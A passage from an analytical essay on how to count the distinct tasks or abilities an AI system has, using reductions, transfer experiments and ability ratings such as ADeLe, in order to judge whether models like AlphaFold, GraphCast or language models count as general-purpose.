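clauses. A school can use it to schedule exams, with exams as corners, time slots as colours and a line between any two exams that share a student. For 100 exams, 2,000 clashes and 20 slots, the formula has 2,000 variables and 59,100 clauses.

In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that every yes-or-no problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution reduces to satisfiability. "Quickly" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Researchers have since shown that satisfiability also reduces to thousands of these problems, including colouring.

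One can count a satisfiability solver as doing one task or thousands, because reductions support either count. For example, the reduction from graph colouring to satisfiability shows that the solver can handle colouring if something translates the problem first. One can conclude that the solver does colouring as well as satisfiability, which adds a task, or that colouring is just satisfiability in another form, which does not.

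Even for someone who has settled that problems are the same task if each reduces to the other, the count depends on how much the translation may cost:

- If the translation may only rename things, exam scheduling and colouring merge, because exams become corners and slots become colours. Colouring and satisfiability stay separate.
- If the time may grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, satisfiability merges with thousands of other problems.
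- If there is no limit, nearly every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve becomes the same task. The translator can work out the exam schedule itself, then hand over the formula "*x*" if a schedule exists and "*x* and not *x*" if none does. The solver gives the right answer but contributes nothing.

If there is no limit on the computation used to translate one task into another, the translator can solve an exam-scheduling problem itself and pass the answer, as a 2 or a 3, to a program that only checks whether a number is even. That program would then count as able to schedule exams. The translator's computation therefore has to be limited, but computer science has many possible limits and no rule for choosing the one that separates tasks.

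The usual limits also concern how the computing resources needed grow with the size of the input, so they are of little use for a fixed list. A translator could store all 214 million predicted structures in the AlphaFold database. It would be enormous, but it would look up each answer quickly.

Reductions also have to run in both directions to partition tasks. Forecasting tomorrow's wind reduces to forecasting all of tomorrow's weather, because one can discard the rest of the forecast, and so does forecasting humidity. If a reduction in one direction were enough to count two tasks as the same, the complete forecast would be the same task as both the wind forecast and the humidity forecast, although neither of those reduces to the other.

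Finally, a reduction guarantees a correct answer but not a fast one. A solver that handles formulas from microchip design in seconds may need weeks for the exam formula. If the competence threshold includes a time limit, the reduction shows only that the solver could schedule exams in principle.

### Irreducible descriptions

*Extended Intelligence* considers using reduction to count what a system can do. It notes that some systems have general strategies that work on many tasks while others specialise, and telling these systems apart requires a principled way to distinguish tasks. The candidate principle is that a system's capacities on two tasks are distinct if the tasks' mathematical descriptions differ and one cannot be reduced to the other. The descriptions are "interpreted", meaning they include what the symbols stand for.

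The principle can show that capacities are distinct but not that they are the same, so at best it gives a minimum count. For example, ten descriptions that do not reduce to one another would show at least ten capacities. *Extended Intelligence* gives three reasons to doubt even that.

Different theorists can describe the same task differently. One might describe making an omelette as a series of hand movements, and another as the temperatures the egg has to reach over time. The same movements heat the egg differently on another stove, so neither description reduces to the other. Under the principle, making an omelette would then count as two capacities, although cooks would consider it one.

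Descriptions of different tasks can also agree on every observed case. "Predict the shape that this protein has in a living cell" and "predict the shape that a laboratory will measure" are different tasks. But if the two shapes match for every protein in the test set, AlphaFold's results cannot show which task it does.

In other cases, different tasks have the same formal description. Suppose two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. One can arrange the nine numbers in a square so that the rows, columns and diagonals are exactly the sets of three that add up to 15. The game therefore has the same structure as noughts and crosses, although someone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly may be slow at the number game.

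Requiring interpreted descriptions does separate these two games, since some symbols stand for numbers in one and for squares in the other. But the distinction then comes from the interpretation, not the mathematics. *Extended Intelligence* likewise concludes that telling tasks apart requires details about the context.

The number of tasks also depends on how finely contexts are distinguished. *Extended Intelligence* counts a maths exam with a calculator as a different task from the same exam without one, because using a calculator takes skills such as entering digits. But if every change of context made a new task, taking an exam in the morning would be a different task from taking it in the evening.

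The paper deals with a similar worry about its own theory by distinguishing *variables* from *parameters*. In the equation of a straight line,

$$y = ax + b$$

In the equation of a line, *y* = *ax* + *b*, *x* and *y* are variables, and *a* and *b* are parameters. Changing *x* moves a point along the same line, while changing *a* gives a different line. Similarly, some features of a context are variables, which can change without making it a new context, and others are parameters, which cannot. *Extended Intelligence* leaves open which features are which, and accepts that all of them might be parameters, in which case every context is distinct.

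Meta-World uses "parametric" for changes that stay within a task, whereas a change of parameter in *Extended Intelligence* makes something new. Despite this difference in terminology, the underlying question is the same. The equation itself doesn't determine whether *a* is a parameter, and someone who wants to study all straight lines at once can treat it as another variable.

### Proposals for a theory of tasks

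In some fields, engineers can relate one test to another. When they test an aeroplane, for example, they know how a change in wind speed affects the flight. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* calls for a theory that would make this possible for AI tasks. The theory should let researchers compare tasks, break them into parts, describe them at different levels of abstraction, construct new ones, measure their complexity and estimate the time and energy they need. Researchers could then compare two systems that had never taken the same test by working out how their tests are related.

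The paper sketches a way to group tasks into *families*. In its example, a system must drive to a target before running out of time or energy. Versions that differ slightly in starting position or energy budget are close relatives, while tennis and football are distant ones. The paper suggests measuring the distance between two tasks by comparing how many of the possible action sequences succeed in each. But this distance does not determine where one task ends and another begins, and the paper acknowledges that a full theory does not exist yet.

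In the master's thesis *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, Belenchia develops the idea with causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Belenchia marks which variables the system can set, which it can observe, and which must reach certain values for success.

The proposal is clear in some cases. Suppose a light comes on when three switches are in the right positions. Adding 997 unconnected switches makes the task harder to learn, but it is still the same task because the extra switches do not affect the solution. Belenchia also proposes a measure of a task's complexity, *intricacy*, which depends on the causal relationships and not on the starting values, so changing where a puck starts would not change the task's intricacy.

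Setting a three-digit code on a bicycle lock could be counted as two small jobs or three, and Belenchia argues that the lock determines which count is right. If each digit has its own wheel, the lock has three independent mechanisms and the job has three parts. If one wheel shows every pair from 00 to 99 and another shows the remaining digit, there are two mechanisms and two parts.

This is an improvement on choosing the parts by taste, but it depends on everyone agreeing that a wheel is one mechanism. Belenchia makes the level of detail part of the task, so an electronic circuit presents different tasks when described by its logic, components or chemistry. The system's sensors and actuators limit how much detail matters, but several levels usually remain within that limit.

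Belenchia also includes the system's body in the task, so washing dishes with robotic arms is a different task from washing them with a swarm of tiny robots. This makes sense for an engineer who has to build the machine, but it is awkward for a breadth score, because systems with different bodies would never do the same task and so could not be compared on a common list.

### The four systems under each criterion

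In this table, a system again counts as general if it can do at least ten tasks, and each system is assumed to be competent at the work it was built for. Each column depends on a choice that the criterion leaves open. The first column uses broad types of input and output, such as "text". In the second, a parameter is anything one could enter on a request form, such as a protein sequence, a place, an altitude or a programming language, except the kind of result wanted. The third allows only automatic translations that take little computation.

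| System | Same inputs, outputs and measure | Same up to parameters | Each reduces to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | 1: narrow | 1 to 5: narrow | As many as the classes of protein somebody lists: either |
| Weather model (GraphCast) | 1: narrow | 11: general | At least 11: general |
| Code model | 1: narrow | 3 to 10: either | 3 to 10, or more than 55: either |
| General language model | 1: narrow | Many: general | Many, where answers are exact: general |

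The first column counts everything a language model does as one task, next-token prediction, and does the same for the protein and weather models. Replacing GraphCast with Aurora would raise the weather model's count to four if each kind of forecast has its own outputs, but that is still narrow.

In the second column, GraphCast qualifies as general by a single task. It forecasts 5 surface variables and 6 upper-air variables, and each upper-air variable counts only once because altitude is treated as a parameter. But both groups include eastward and northward wind as separate variables. If direction is also treated as a parameter, the count falls to 9 and GraphCast is narrow. The general language model is less likely to be reclassified as narrow, although treating the whole instruction as a parameter would reduce its count to one.

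Reduction merges fewer tasks than one might expect. Forecasting for Paris and forecasting for Nairobi differ only in a parameter, but no quick computation turns one forecast into the other. Even wind speed can be calculated from the eastward and northward winds by Pythagoras' theorem only if both are known exactly. If a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, the average eastward wind is zero, and applying the theorem to the averages gives a speed of zero instead of 10.

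For the code model, the count depends on what users will accept. Automatic translators exist between some programming languages, so a model could write in one language and let a translator produce the others. Those languages count as one task if the program only has to run, but as separate tasks if other programmers have to read and maintain it and the translated version isn't good enough for that.

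Reduction is less useful for much of what a general language model does, because it requires a definite fact about which answers are correct. Many summaries of the same report, for example, can be equally good.

For proteins, reduction can only compare tasks that someone has already defined. No efficient procedure turns an enzyme into an antibody whose shape would reveal the enzyme's, so if a biologist lists twelve classes of protein, reduction leaves all twelve as separate tasks. A biologist might have more success merging the task for pairs of proteins with the task for single proteins, by joining two proteins with a flexible chain of amino acids and submitting the result as one protein. Whether this works depends on how the joined protein folds, which has to be settled by experiment rather than mathematics.

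## Counting tasks by what is learned together

An experiment can test whether two sets of instances are one task by training a system on the first set and measuring its performance on the second. If training on one set brings competence on the other, they are one task; otherwise they are two. A cook who has learned to make cheese omelettes can make mushroom omelettes without another lesson, so these are one task. The same cook may not know how to make bread, which would then be a separate task.

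A biologist who can move on to the next protein without further training is therefore repeating one task. Likewise, AlphaFold does one task 200 million times, as long as learning from some proteins is enough to predict the structures of the rest.

Transfer is the gain in performance on one task from training on another. Here, transfer only determines which instances count as the same task, so a system gets no extra breadth for learning quickly.

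*Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (2026) offers a useful scale. It compares the gain from recordings in another language with the gain from the same amount of additional recordings in the language under test. For tasks *A* and *B*, the equivalent is

$$\tau(A \to B) = \frac{\text{gain on } B \text{ from training on } A}{\text{gain on } B \text{ from as much extra training on } B}$$

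Suppose 100 practice omelettes raise a cook's success rate with omelettes by 10 percentage points, and 100 practice frittatas raise the omelette rate by 8. The transfer from frittatas to omelettes is then 8/10, or 0.8. A value of 1 means that training on the other task helps as much as training on the task itself, 0 means that it has no effect, and a negative value means that it makes performance worse.

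### Twenty-six ways of looking at a room

*Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) measured transfer among 26 computer vision tasks, including estimating how far each point is from the camera (depth) and which way each surface faces (surface normals). The pictures showed the insides of about 600 buildings. Every picture came with an answer for every task, so differences between the pictures could not explain differences in transfer.

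The experiment had three main steps:

1. Train a separate network for each task on 120,000 pictures.
2. Keep the part of the network that turns a picture into an internal description, and train a small new part to get the answers to a different task from that description. The new part learned from at most 16,000 pictures.
3. For each target task, compare the sources by counting the test pictures on which one did better than another.

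Zamir and colleagues were surprised to find that learning surface normals helped with learning depth more than the reverse, because one can easily calculate normals from depth. They also grouped the tasks by which other tasks each one helped, and got a tree whose main branches matched familiar categories: 2D image features, 3D shape, simple geometry such as vanishing points, and the meaning of a scene. Cutting the tree near the trunk gives four tasks and cutting it at the tips gives 26, so someone still has to choose how finely to divide them.

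The comparisons in the third step also give only a ranking. They can show that normals are the best source for depth, but not whether the transfer is high enough to count the two as one task.

Another choice is how much training on the new task to allow. A network that produces depths cannot produce surface normals without any further training, so if none is allowed, the two count as separate tasks whatever the network has learned. With unlimited training, the network can learn the new task from scratch, and its earlier training hardly matters. Zamir and colleagues kept the new part of the network small and its training short, to find information that was easy to extract.

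Measuring transfer also takes a lot of computing. Zamir and colleagues tested about 3,000 combinations of sources and targets, which took 47,886 GPU hours. O\*NET's 18,838 task statements would give about 355 million ordered pairs, not counting combinations of several sources.

### Learning in sequence and learning at the same time

The networks in *Taskonomy* learned one task and then another. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) asked whether the same pairs also work well together when a network learns both at once. In each of four settings, they took five tasks from the *Taskonomy* collection and trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations. The settings differed in network size, amount of data or choice of tasks.

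Transfer between tasks did not predict the gains from training them together. The correlations between the two in the four settings were −0.12, −0.14, −0.235 and −0.153. Each was calculated from only ten pairs of tasks, so a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed, but there was no sign of a strong one. In the first set of five tasks, depth and surface normals had the highest transfer of any pair, yet the small network trained on both did 0.54% worse on average than separate networks trained on each.

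The results also depended on the size of the network. The gains and losses for pairs of tasks in the small network had a correlation of 0.08 with those in the large one. Zamir and colleagues had also varied the size of their networks, but their map of transfer hardly changed, so this instability may be specific to joint training.

Learning surface normals again helped other tasks more than those tasks helped with normals. In 15 of 16 cases, the other task improved when a network learned both, while performance on normals tended to fall. In the large network, learning both improved the detection of distinctive points in a picture by 89% and made performance on normals 10% worse. "Learned together" can therefore mean at least two things, and which tasks are merged depends on the meaning used.

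### What counts as an unseen task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained FLAN, a language model from Google, to follow written instructions and tested whether this helped with tasks it had not been trained on. A model trained on one set of film reviews has an advantage on another, so a fair test needed a stricter criterion for distinct tasks than that of some earlier work, which had counted a task as unseen if its particular dataset was absent from training.

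Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset from any of its clusters. To test reading comprehension, they trained a fresh copy of the model on the other clusters.

The instructions helped FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, even though FLAN had not trained on the type of task each one tested. Training on other clusters improved performance on the held-out clusters in models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but worsened it in models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

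If any positive transfer is enough to merge tasks, the clusters start to merge in large models but stay separate in small ones. This is a weak standard, because the gains do not show that practising translation improves reading comprehension nearly as much as practising reading comprehension does. Wei and colleagues also had to choose the clusters before they could measure transfer between them.

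### A distance that differs by direction

Several of these results run mainly one way. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, build this into their mathematics. Their distance from one task to another is, roughly, how much more there is to learn for someone who can already do the first. For tasks given by the datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$, it is

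$$d_\beta(D_1 \to D_2) = \max_{p_1}\,\min_{p_2} K(p_2 \mid p_1)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the simplest models that solve the first and second tasks, and $\beta$ sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. $K(p_2 \mid p_1)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that produces $p_2$ from $p_1$. A task may have several equally good solutions, so the formula uses the least helpful solution to the first task and the solution to the second that the shortest program can produce from it.

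The distance from a complex task to a simpler one it contains is short, but the distance in the other direction is long. Achille and colleagues prove this for merged tasks whose input includes a number identifying the task to perform. Given enough data, a solution to the merged task of translating and summarising is close to a solution for translating alone. Going from translating to the merged task is as far as going from translating to summarising. The distance therefore reflects that the merged task contains more than translating alone, although a bare count treats it as one task.

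Nobody can calculate the shortest program in general, so Achille and colleagues also offer a version for a particular kind of network and training method. This version is easier to compute but lacks several properties of a distance. They discuss pairs of tasks that are close by such measures, even though a network that has learned one cannot learn the other through the usual small steps of training.

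### Programming languages

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained models on pairs drawn from seven programming languages. Half of each model's training text was in the language under test, and the other half was either in a second language or a repeat of the first half. For six of the seven languages, every second language improved the results. The largest gain was for Java, where adding C# cut the prediction error by 20.5% compared with repeating the Java code.

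Python was the exception. Adding it improved predictions in all six other languages, but five of those languages made predictions in Python slightly worse when added to it. For example, adding Python to Rust reduced the error by 3.87%, while adding Rust to Python increased it by 2.72%.

Transfer looks better in these figures than it would under the formula for $\tau$. Yang and colleagues compared training on the second language with training on repeated code, from which a model learns less than from fresh code. They also gave every model plenty of training in the language being tested, so the gains do not show that a model trained only on C# would be competent in Java.

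Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *Parallel-SFT*. They rewarded Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for correct solutions to competition problems in one programming language, then tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the tested language helped consistently, but training in another language helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the underlying model before the practice stage on solutions to the same 3,111 problems in eight languages, none of them Go, PHP or Ruby. Practice in one language then carried over better to those three. The improvement was smaller for a model that had seen all eight languages but never the same problem in two of them. The languages and problems were the same in both cases, so changing the learner moved the results towards a lower count of tasks.

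After the parallel training, the model also had more similar internal representations of programs that do the same thing in different languages, and Wu and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the transfer. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) looked for a language at the centre of such representations in three code models. They found regions of related languages but no universal centre. That could support counting by region, although similar representations do not guarantee that training in one language brings competence in another. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) also groups programming languages into families, to help choose which to train on first.

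### Unfamiliar proteins

There is a strong case for counting structure prediction for ordinary proteins as a single task. *Memorization bias impacts modeling of alternative conformational states* notes that AlphaFold 2 has done well in blind contests on structures outside its training data. The model has also succeeded on some proteins for which no structure of a related protein was available.

Transfer is weaker for some other proteins. The same paper describes proteins that switch between two folds, one of which could have been in AlphaFold's training data. More than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 included the other fold in only 35% of cases. For proteins bound to small molecules, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that the accuracy of four predictors, including AlphaFold 3, rises with similarity to their training data.

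Structure predictors have mixed results on designed proteins. *Evolutionary constraints on protein fold diversity* (2026) reports that the best predictors get some newly designed folds right, but not most. *SimpleFold* (2025), a simpler predictor, did better than AlphaFold 2 on 62 designed proteins that neither had seen in training. These results are compatible, since a designed protein may still have a familiar fold.

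New folds, like AlphaFold's other weak spots, may just be harder instances of the same task. To measure transfer, researchers would have to train a second system on new folds and see how much better it did than AlphaFold.

Some learning also carries over from proteins to other subjects. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, trained a general language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the structures of 1,000 proteins, with questions such as whether two amino acids in a chain touch. Its average accuracy rose from 45.09% to 48.33% on ten test sets covering subjects such as chemistry, networks of connected points and spatial puzzles. Training on answers from a random structure added only 0.92 points, so the real protein structures seem to matter. Another model, Gemma-4-12B, did not improve from training on the protein questions.

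If two tasks counted as one whenever learning one improved performance on the other, predicting protein structure and solving chemistry problems would be the same task for Qwen and different tasks for Gemma. Requiring that learning one task produce competence at the other avoids this. Qwen's largest gain was on a hard set of questions about networks, and it still got about 60% of the questions wrong. *RumiFold* (2026), which teaches a language model to predict protein structures, similarly treats protein function as something to test separately.

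### New regions and stronger storms

*3DTCR* (2026) presents a model that adds fine detail to global forecasts of tropical cyclones. The model learned only from storms in the western North Pacific. Without further training, it produced plausible, more intense storm centres for Tropical Storm John in the eastern Pacific and Hurricane Milton in the North Atlantic. There were no equally detailed reference data for either storm, so its developers describe the evidence as qualitative. These two cases are weak evidence that forecasting for all regions is one task.

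A storm's strength may be a better boundary between tasks than its location. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI weather model could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most severe class, when its training data included weaker tropical cyclones but not the strongest ones.

More recent models do well on cyclones in normal use. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 storms. The two in operational use improved on the leading physics-based forecasts by a larger proportion near cyclones than worldwide. But the training data still included strong storms, so the test does not show that learning to forecast weak storms enables a model to forecast strong ones.

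### When transfer gives no partition

Like similarity, transfer comes in degrees, and a cut-off may fail to give a partition, as it did with Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. Suppose transfer in both directions is 0.8 between *A* and *B* and between *B* and *C*, but 0.5 between *A* and *C*.

| Tasks are the same if transfer is at least | Pairs that count as the same | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
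| 0.9 | None | 3 |
| 0.7 | *A* and *B*; *B* and *C* | No partition |
| 0.5 | All three | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, *B* belongs with both *A* and *C*, but *A* and *C* do not belong together.

One of FLAN's task clusters combined reading comprehension with common sense. When Wei and colleagues tested a model on this cluster, they excluded the separate reading comprehension and common-sense clusters from its training because they considered both too similar to the combined one. But they could train on the common-sense cluster when testing reading comprehension.

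One fix is to group tasks whenever a chain of close pairs connects them. This makes *A*, *B* and *C* one task, but a long enough chain can join two tasks with no transfer between them. Another fix is to require every pair in a group to be close. This gives two tasks, but *B* can go with either *A* or *C*, and the numbers don't determine which.

A proper distance does not solve the problem. The one from Achille and colleagues obeys the triangle inequality up to a constant, so the direct distance from *A* to *C* is no greater than the distance through *B*, up to that constant. But if *A* and *C* are each 2 from *B*, they can still be 4 apart. A cut-off of 3 then groups *A* with *B* and *B* with *C*, but not *A* with *C*, which is the same contradiction. When transfer runs only one way, the count also depends on how a group is defined. Python and Rust stay apart if a group requires transfer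 in both directions, but may merge if one direction is enough.

### Failing together

A related test is whether two abilities fail together. If they always do, they may be one task, but if either can fail without the other, they are probably two. An advantage of this test is that researchers can run it on a finished system, for instance by switching off parts of the network.

AlphaFold often finds the first shape of a fold-switching protein but not the second, so on this test the two abilities are separate in at least one direction. But abilities can also fail together for reasons unrelated to what the system has learned. A language model that loses track of long texts will fail at both long translations and long contracts, while still handling short ones. Grouping abilities by failure would then put long texts in one task and short texts in another, with translation split between them.

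### Better learners and fewer tasks

The table applies the criterion to the four systems, with the same threshold of ten tasks and the same assumption of competence as before.

| System | Tasks, counted by transfer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | 1, or about 4 if new folds, second shapes and binding partners count separately | Narrow |
| Weather model (GraphCast) | A few if a little training on each new variable is allowed, at least 11 if none is | Either |
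| Code model | Few if practice carries over between languages, up to 55 or more if it does not | Either |
| General language model | Few if it learns like a large FLAN model, at least 12 if it learns like a small one | Either |

The protein predictor's count is the most stable because much of what a system learns from some proteins carries over to others. GraphCast's count depends on how much training is allowed, since a network trained only to predict temperatures cannot predict winds without more training.

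Counting tasks by each model's own transfer can classify a general language model as narrow. Suppose two language models are equally good at all 12 of FLAN's clusters, but the first needed separate training for each cluster, while the second learned one and could then do the rest. If clusters that a model learns together count as one task, the first model does 12 tasks and is general, while the second does one and is narrow. Yet users can get the same work from both, and most people would call the second the more general learner.

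Real systems already show signs of this. Instruction training carried over between clusters only in the larger FLAN models. *ATLAS* (2025), which measured transfer between 30 human languages, also found that adding languages to a model's training does less harm to each one when the model is larger. If this trend continues, better models will count as doing fewer tasks, and a perfect learner as doing only one.

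The solution is to count tasks with one reference learner and use that count for every system, which would give both language models the same score. But someone has to choose the reference, and the choice affects the count. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reference, Python and Ruby may be separate tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that human programmers can learn an algorithm in one language and reproduce it in others, so the two languages are more likely to be one task if the reference is a human programmer. If a regulator replaced its reference model with a better one, systems that had not changed could stop counting as general.

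## Counting required abilities instead of tasks

A count based on transfer depends on the learner. Another approach ignores learning and counts the abilities that the tasks require. A kitchen may offer 20 dishes, but cooking them all might take only five abilities, such as using a knife, controlling heat, timing, seasoning and shaping dough. By this count, a system's breadth is the number of distinct abilities it has at a sufficient level. If a cook can already control heat and time dishes well, new egg dishes that need only those two abilities add nothing to the cook's breadth, however many there are.

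Counting abilities seems to solve the problem with AlphaFold. If every protein requires the same abilities, 200 million proteins count no more than one, and nobody has to decide whether enzymes and antibodies are separate tasks.

### Fourteen abilities reduced to four

Burden and colleagues turned this criterion into a procedure for applying the AI Act. They started with 14 abilities from earlier work by Tolan and colleagues on how AI affects occupations. That list expands on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by finding which test results tend to rise and fall together across people.

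Burden and colleagues kept four of the 14, partly to make testing less work for developers:

- attention and search, such as finding the relevant item in a stream of data
- comprehension and compositional expression, which means understanding and producing language or other meaningful content
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

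The ten they dropped include planning, navigation, visual processing and metacognition. They explain, for instance, that a model can do much demanding mental work without sensorimotor skills. They accept that others could defend a different selection. Morris and colleagues would probably choose differently, since they require metacognitive tasks for generality.

### Rating what each question demands

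Burden and colleagues measure the four abilities with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). ADeLe rates each test question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for cognitive abilities, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for other things that make a question hard.

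For example, in one task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. According to Zhou and colleagues, working out where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model assigns the ratings using written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked how well it does this.

The ratings make it possible to measure a model's level on one ability, such as quantitative reasoning:

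1. Give the model a large set of rated questions.
2. Take the questions that rate 3 for quantitative reasoning, and discard any that rate above 3 for another ability. This way, difficult reading does not count against the model's arithmetic.
3. Calculate the share of the remaining questions that the model gets right, and do the same for the other levels.
4. Find the level at which the model gets half the questions right.

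If a model gets 70% right at level 3 and 30% at level 4, its level is about 3.5.

One of the two extra scales, volume, addresses the problem of what counts as an instance. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise made up of ten simple additions, all of which must be answered correctly. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time gets all ten right only about 35% of the time, although the exercise takes no more reasoning ability than a single addition. A ten-day weather forecast likewise requires the same abilities whether it counts as one instance or ten.

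Good evidence suggests that the ratings capture something real. Burden and colleagues report that ADeLe routinely scores at least 0.85 when predicting a model's results on new questions, meaning that, given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, ADeLe gives the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time. But good predictions do not establish that there are 18 things to rate, or that four of them make a model general.

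### How the threshold changes the verdict

Burden and colleagues consider two ways to classify a model by its levels. A regulator could average the levels and compare the result with a threshold, or require the model to reach the threshold in a certain number of domains. They tried both methods on 15 language models, all now old. The strongest was OpenAI's o1.

The type of average hardly mattered. A weak domain lowers the geometric and harmonic means more than the arithmetic mean, but these models' abilities were fairly even across domains. For o1, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means were 5.33, 5.26 and 5.19. Burden and colleagues tested thresholds from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Judging by their table of means, each model would get the same verdict at every threshold whichever mean was used.

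The threshold mattered much more, as these counts from the same table show.

| Threshold | Models that pass, out of 15 | Models that passed the previous threshold but fail this one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | |
| 3.75 | 5 | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.2 90B, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
| 4.0 | 4 | GPT-4o |
| 4.25 | 3 | DeepSeek's distilled 14B model |
| 4.5 | 1 | DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, o1-mini |

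Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but they write that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well and includes models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o fails at 4.0 in their table, because its arithmetic mean is 3.90 and its other two means are lower. DeepSeek's 14B model, a small model trained on a larger model's answers, passes with 4.13, though few people would call it general-purpose while denying that GPT-4o is.

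Using GPT-4o to judge the threshold also means people already have a view about which models are general and adjust the number to match.

It is also unclear how demanding a level of 4.0 is. Burden and colleagues propose recalibrating the scale so that one person in 1,000 can solve a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 4. If the current levels matched that scale, 4.0 would be a strange threshold for mere competence.

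Changing the number of domains that a model must pass also changed several verdicts. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three of the four domains, but they tested this rule on six dimensions, having split one domain into comprehension and expression and another into logical and quantitative reasoning. A model that passes only those four dimensions has passed four of the six dimensions but only two of the four domains. If a regulator requires more than half, the model is general by the first count and narrow by the second. The result therefore depends on how finely abilities are divided, just as a count of tasks depends on how finely tasks are divided.

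### Models that cannot take instructions

Step 2 of the procedure excludes any model that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks, so AlphaFold and GraphCast would not reach these tests. The instructions can be a few worked examples instead of written text. AlphaFold takes a protein sequence and GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere, and neither can be instructed to do a different task.

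The exclusion saves time and also prevents misleading ability scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that the ADeLe questions are all text, but suppose somebody rated the question "What shape does this protein have?" A person working this out from the sequence would need a great deal of quantitative and logical reasoning, so the question might rate 5 or more. AlphaFold gets most such questions right, so it would seem to reason better than most of the 15 language models.

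That conclusion would be wrong, because AlphaFold cannot use this supposed reasoning ability on anything else. A language model is tested on thousands of varied questions, so if it does well on those that need reasoning, reasoning is a plausible explanation. AlphaFold is tested on only one kind of question, so we cannot tell from its results whether it can reason or is just good at predicting protein structures. Without step 2, someone using the method could conclude that a specialized system has abilities it lacks.

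Step 2 therefore replaces the count of abilities for exactly the systems whose count is disputed. AlphaFold is narrow because of what its users can ask for, not because anyone has found that predicting protein structure requires few abilities. This resembles the earlier test of whether users have anything left to specify after providing their material.

Counting required abilities instead of tasks has the advantage that nobody can change the verdict on AlphaFold by dividing proteins into more tasks. It fails step 2 whether proteins make up one task or 200 million.

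But a system can be broad without being able to take instructions. A household robot might notice what needs doing and cook, clean, mend clothes and look after the garden, but ignore all requests. Most people would call it general, yet step 2 would exclude it.

The word "flexible" also needs interpretation. AlphaFold 3's users can ask for the structure of a protein alone or bound to DNA, so they have some choice. Anyone who says this choice is not flexible enough is judging that the two requests are too alike, which is the kind of judgement that counting abilities was supposed to avoid.

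The result can also depend on the software around a model. If a company put a chatbot in front of AlphaFold, the combination would take instructions. Burden and colleagues point out that users cannot instruct a language model that has no interface. They advise policymakers to decide which components count as part of the model under test.

### Ten human abilities at 10% each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They also start with CHC theory, but use ten abilities and give each one 10% of the total score. A system reaches 100%, and counts as AGI, if it can do all the tasks they specify for these abilities.

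| Ability | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

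On their website, Hendrycks and colleagues still give only these two totals, so the scores say little about current models.

Weighting the abilities equally has odd results. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system that scores 90% on speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it cannot store any new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% could still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities along with the total.

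*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that strengths should not make up for such gaps and tries stricter averages. GPT-5 scores 58% with the arithmetic mean (a point more than in the table), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. The type of average made little difference for the models in Burden and colleagues' test, but it matters here because one of GPT-5's scores is zero.

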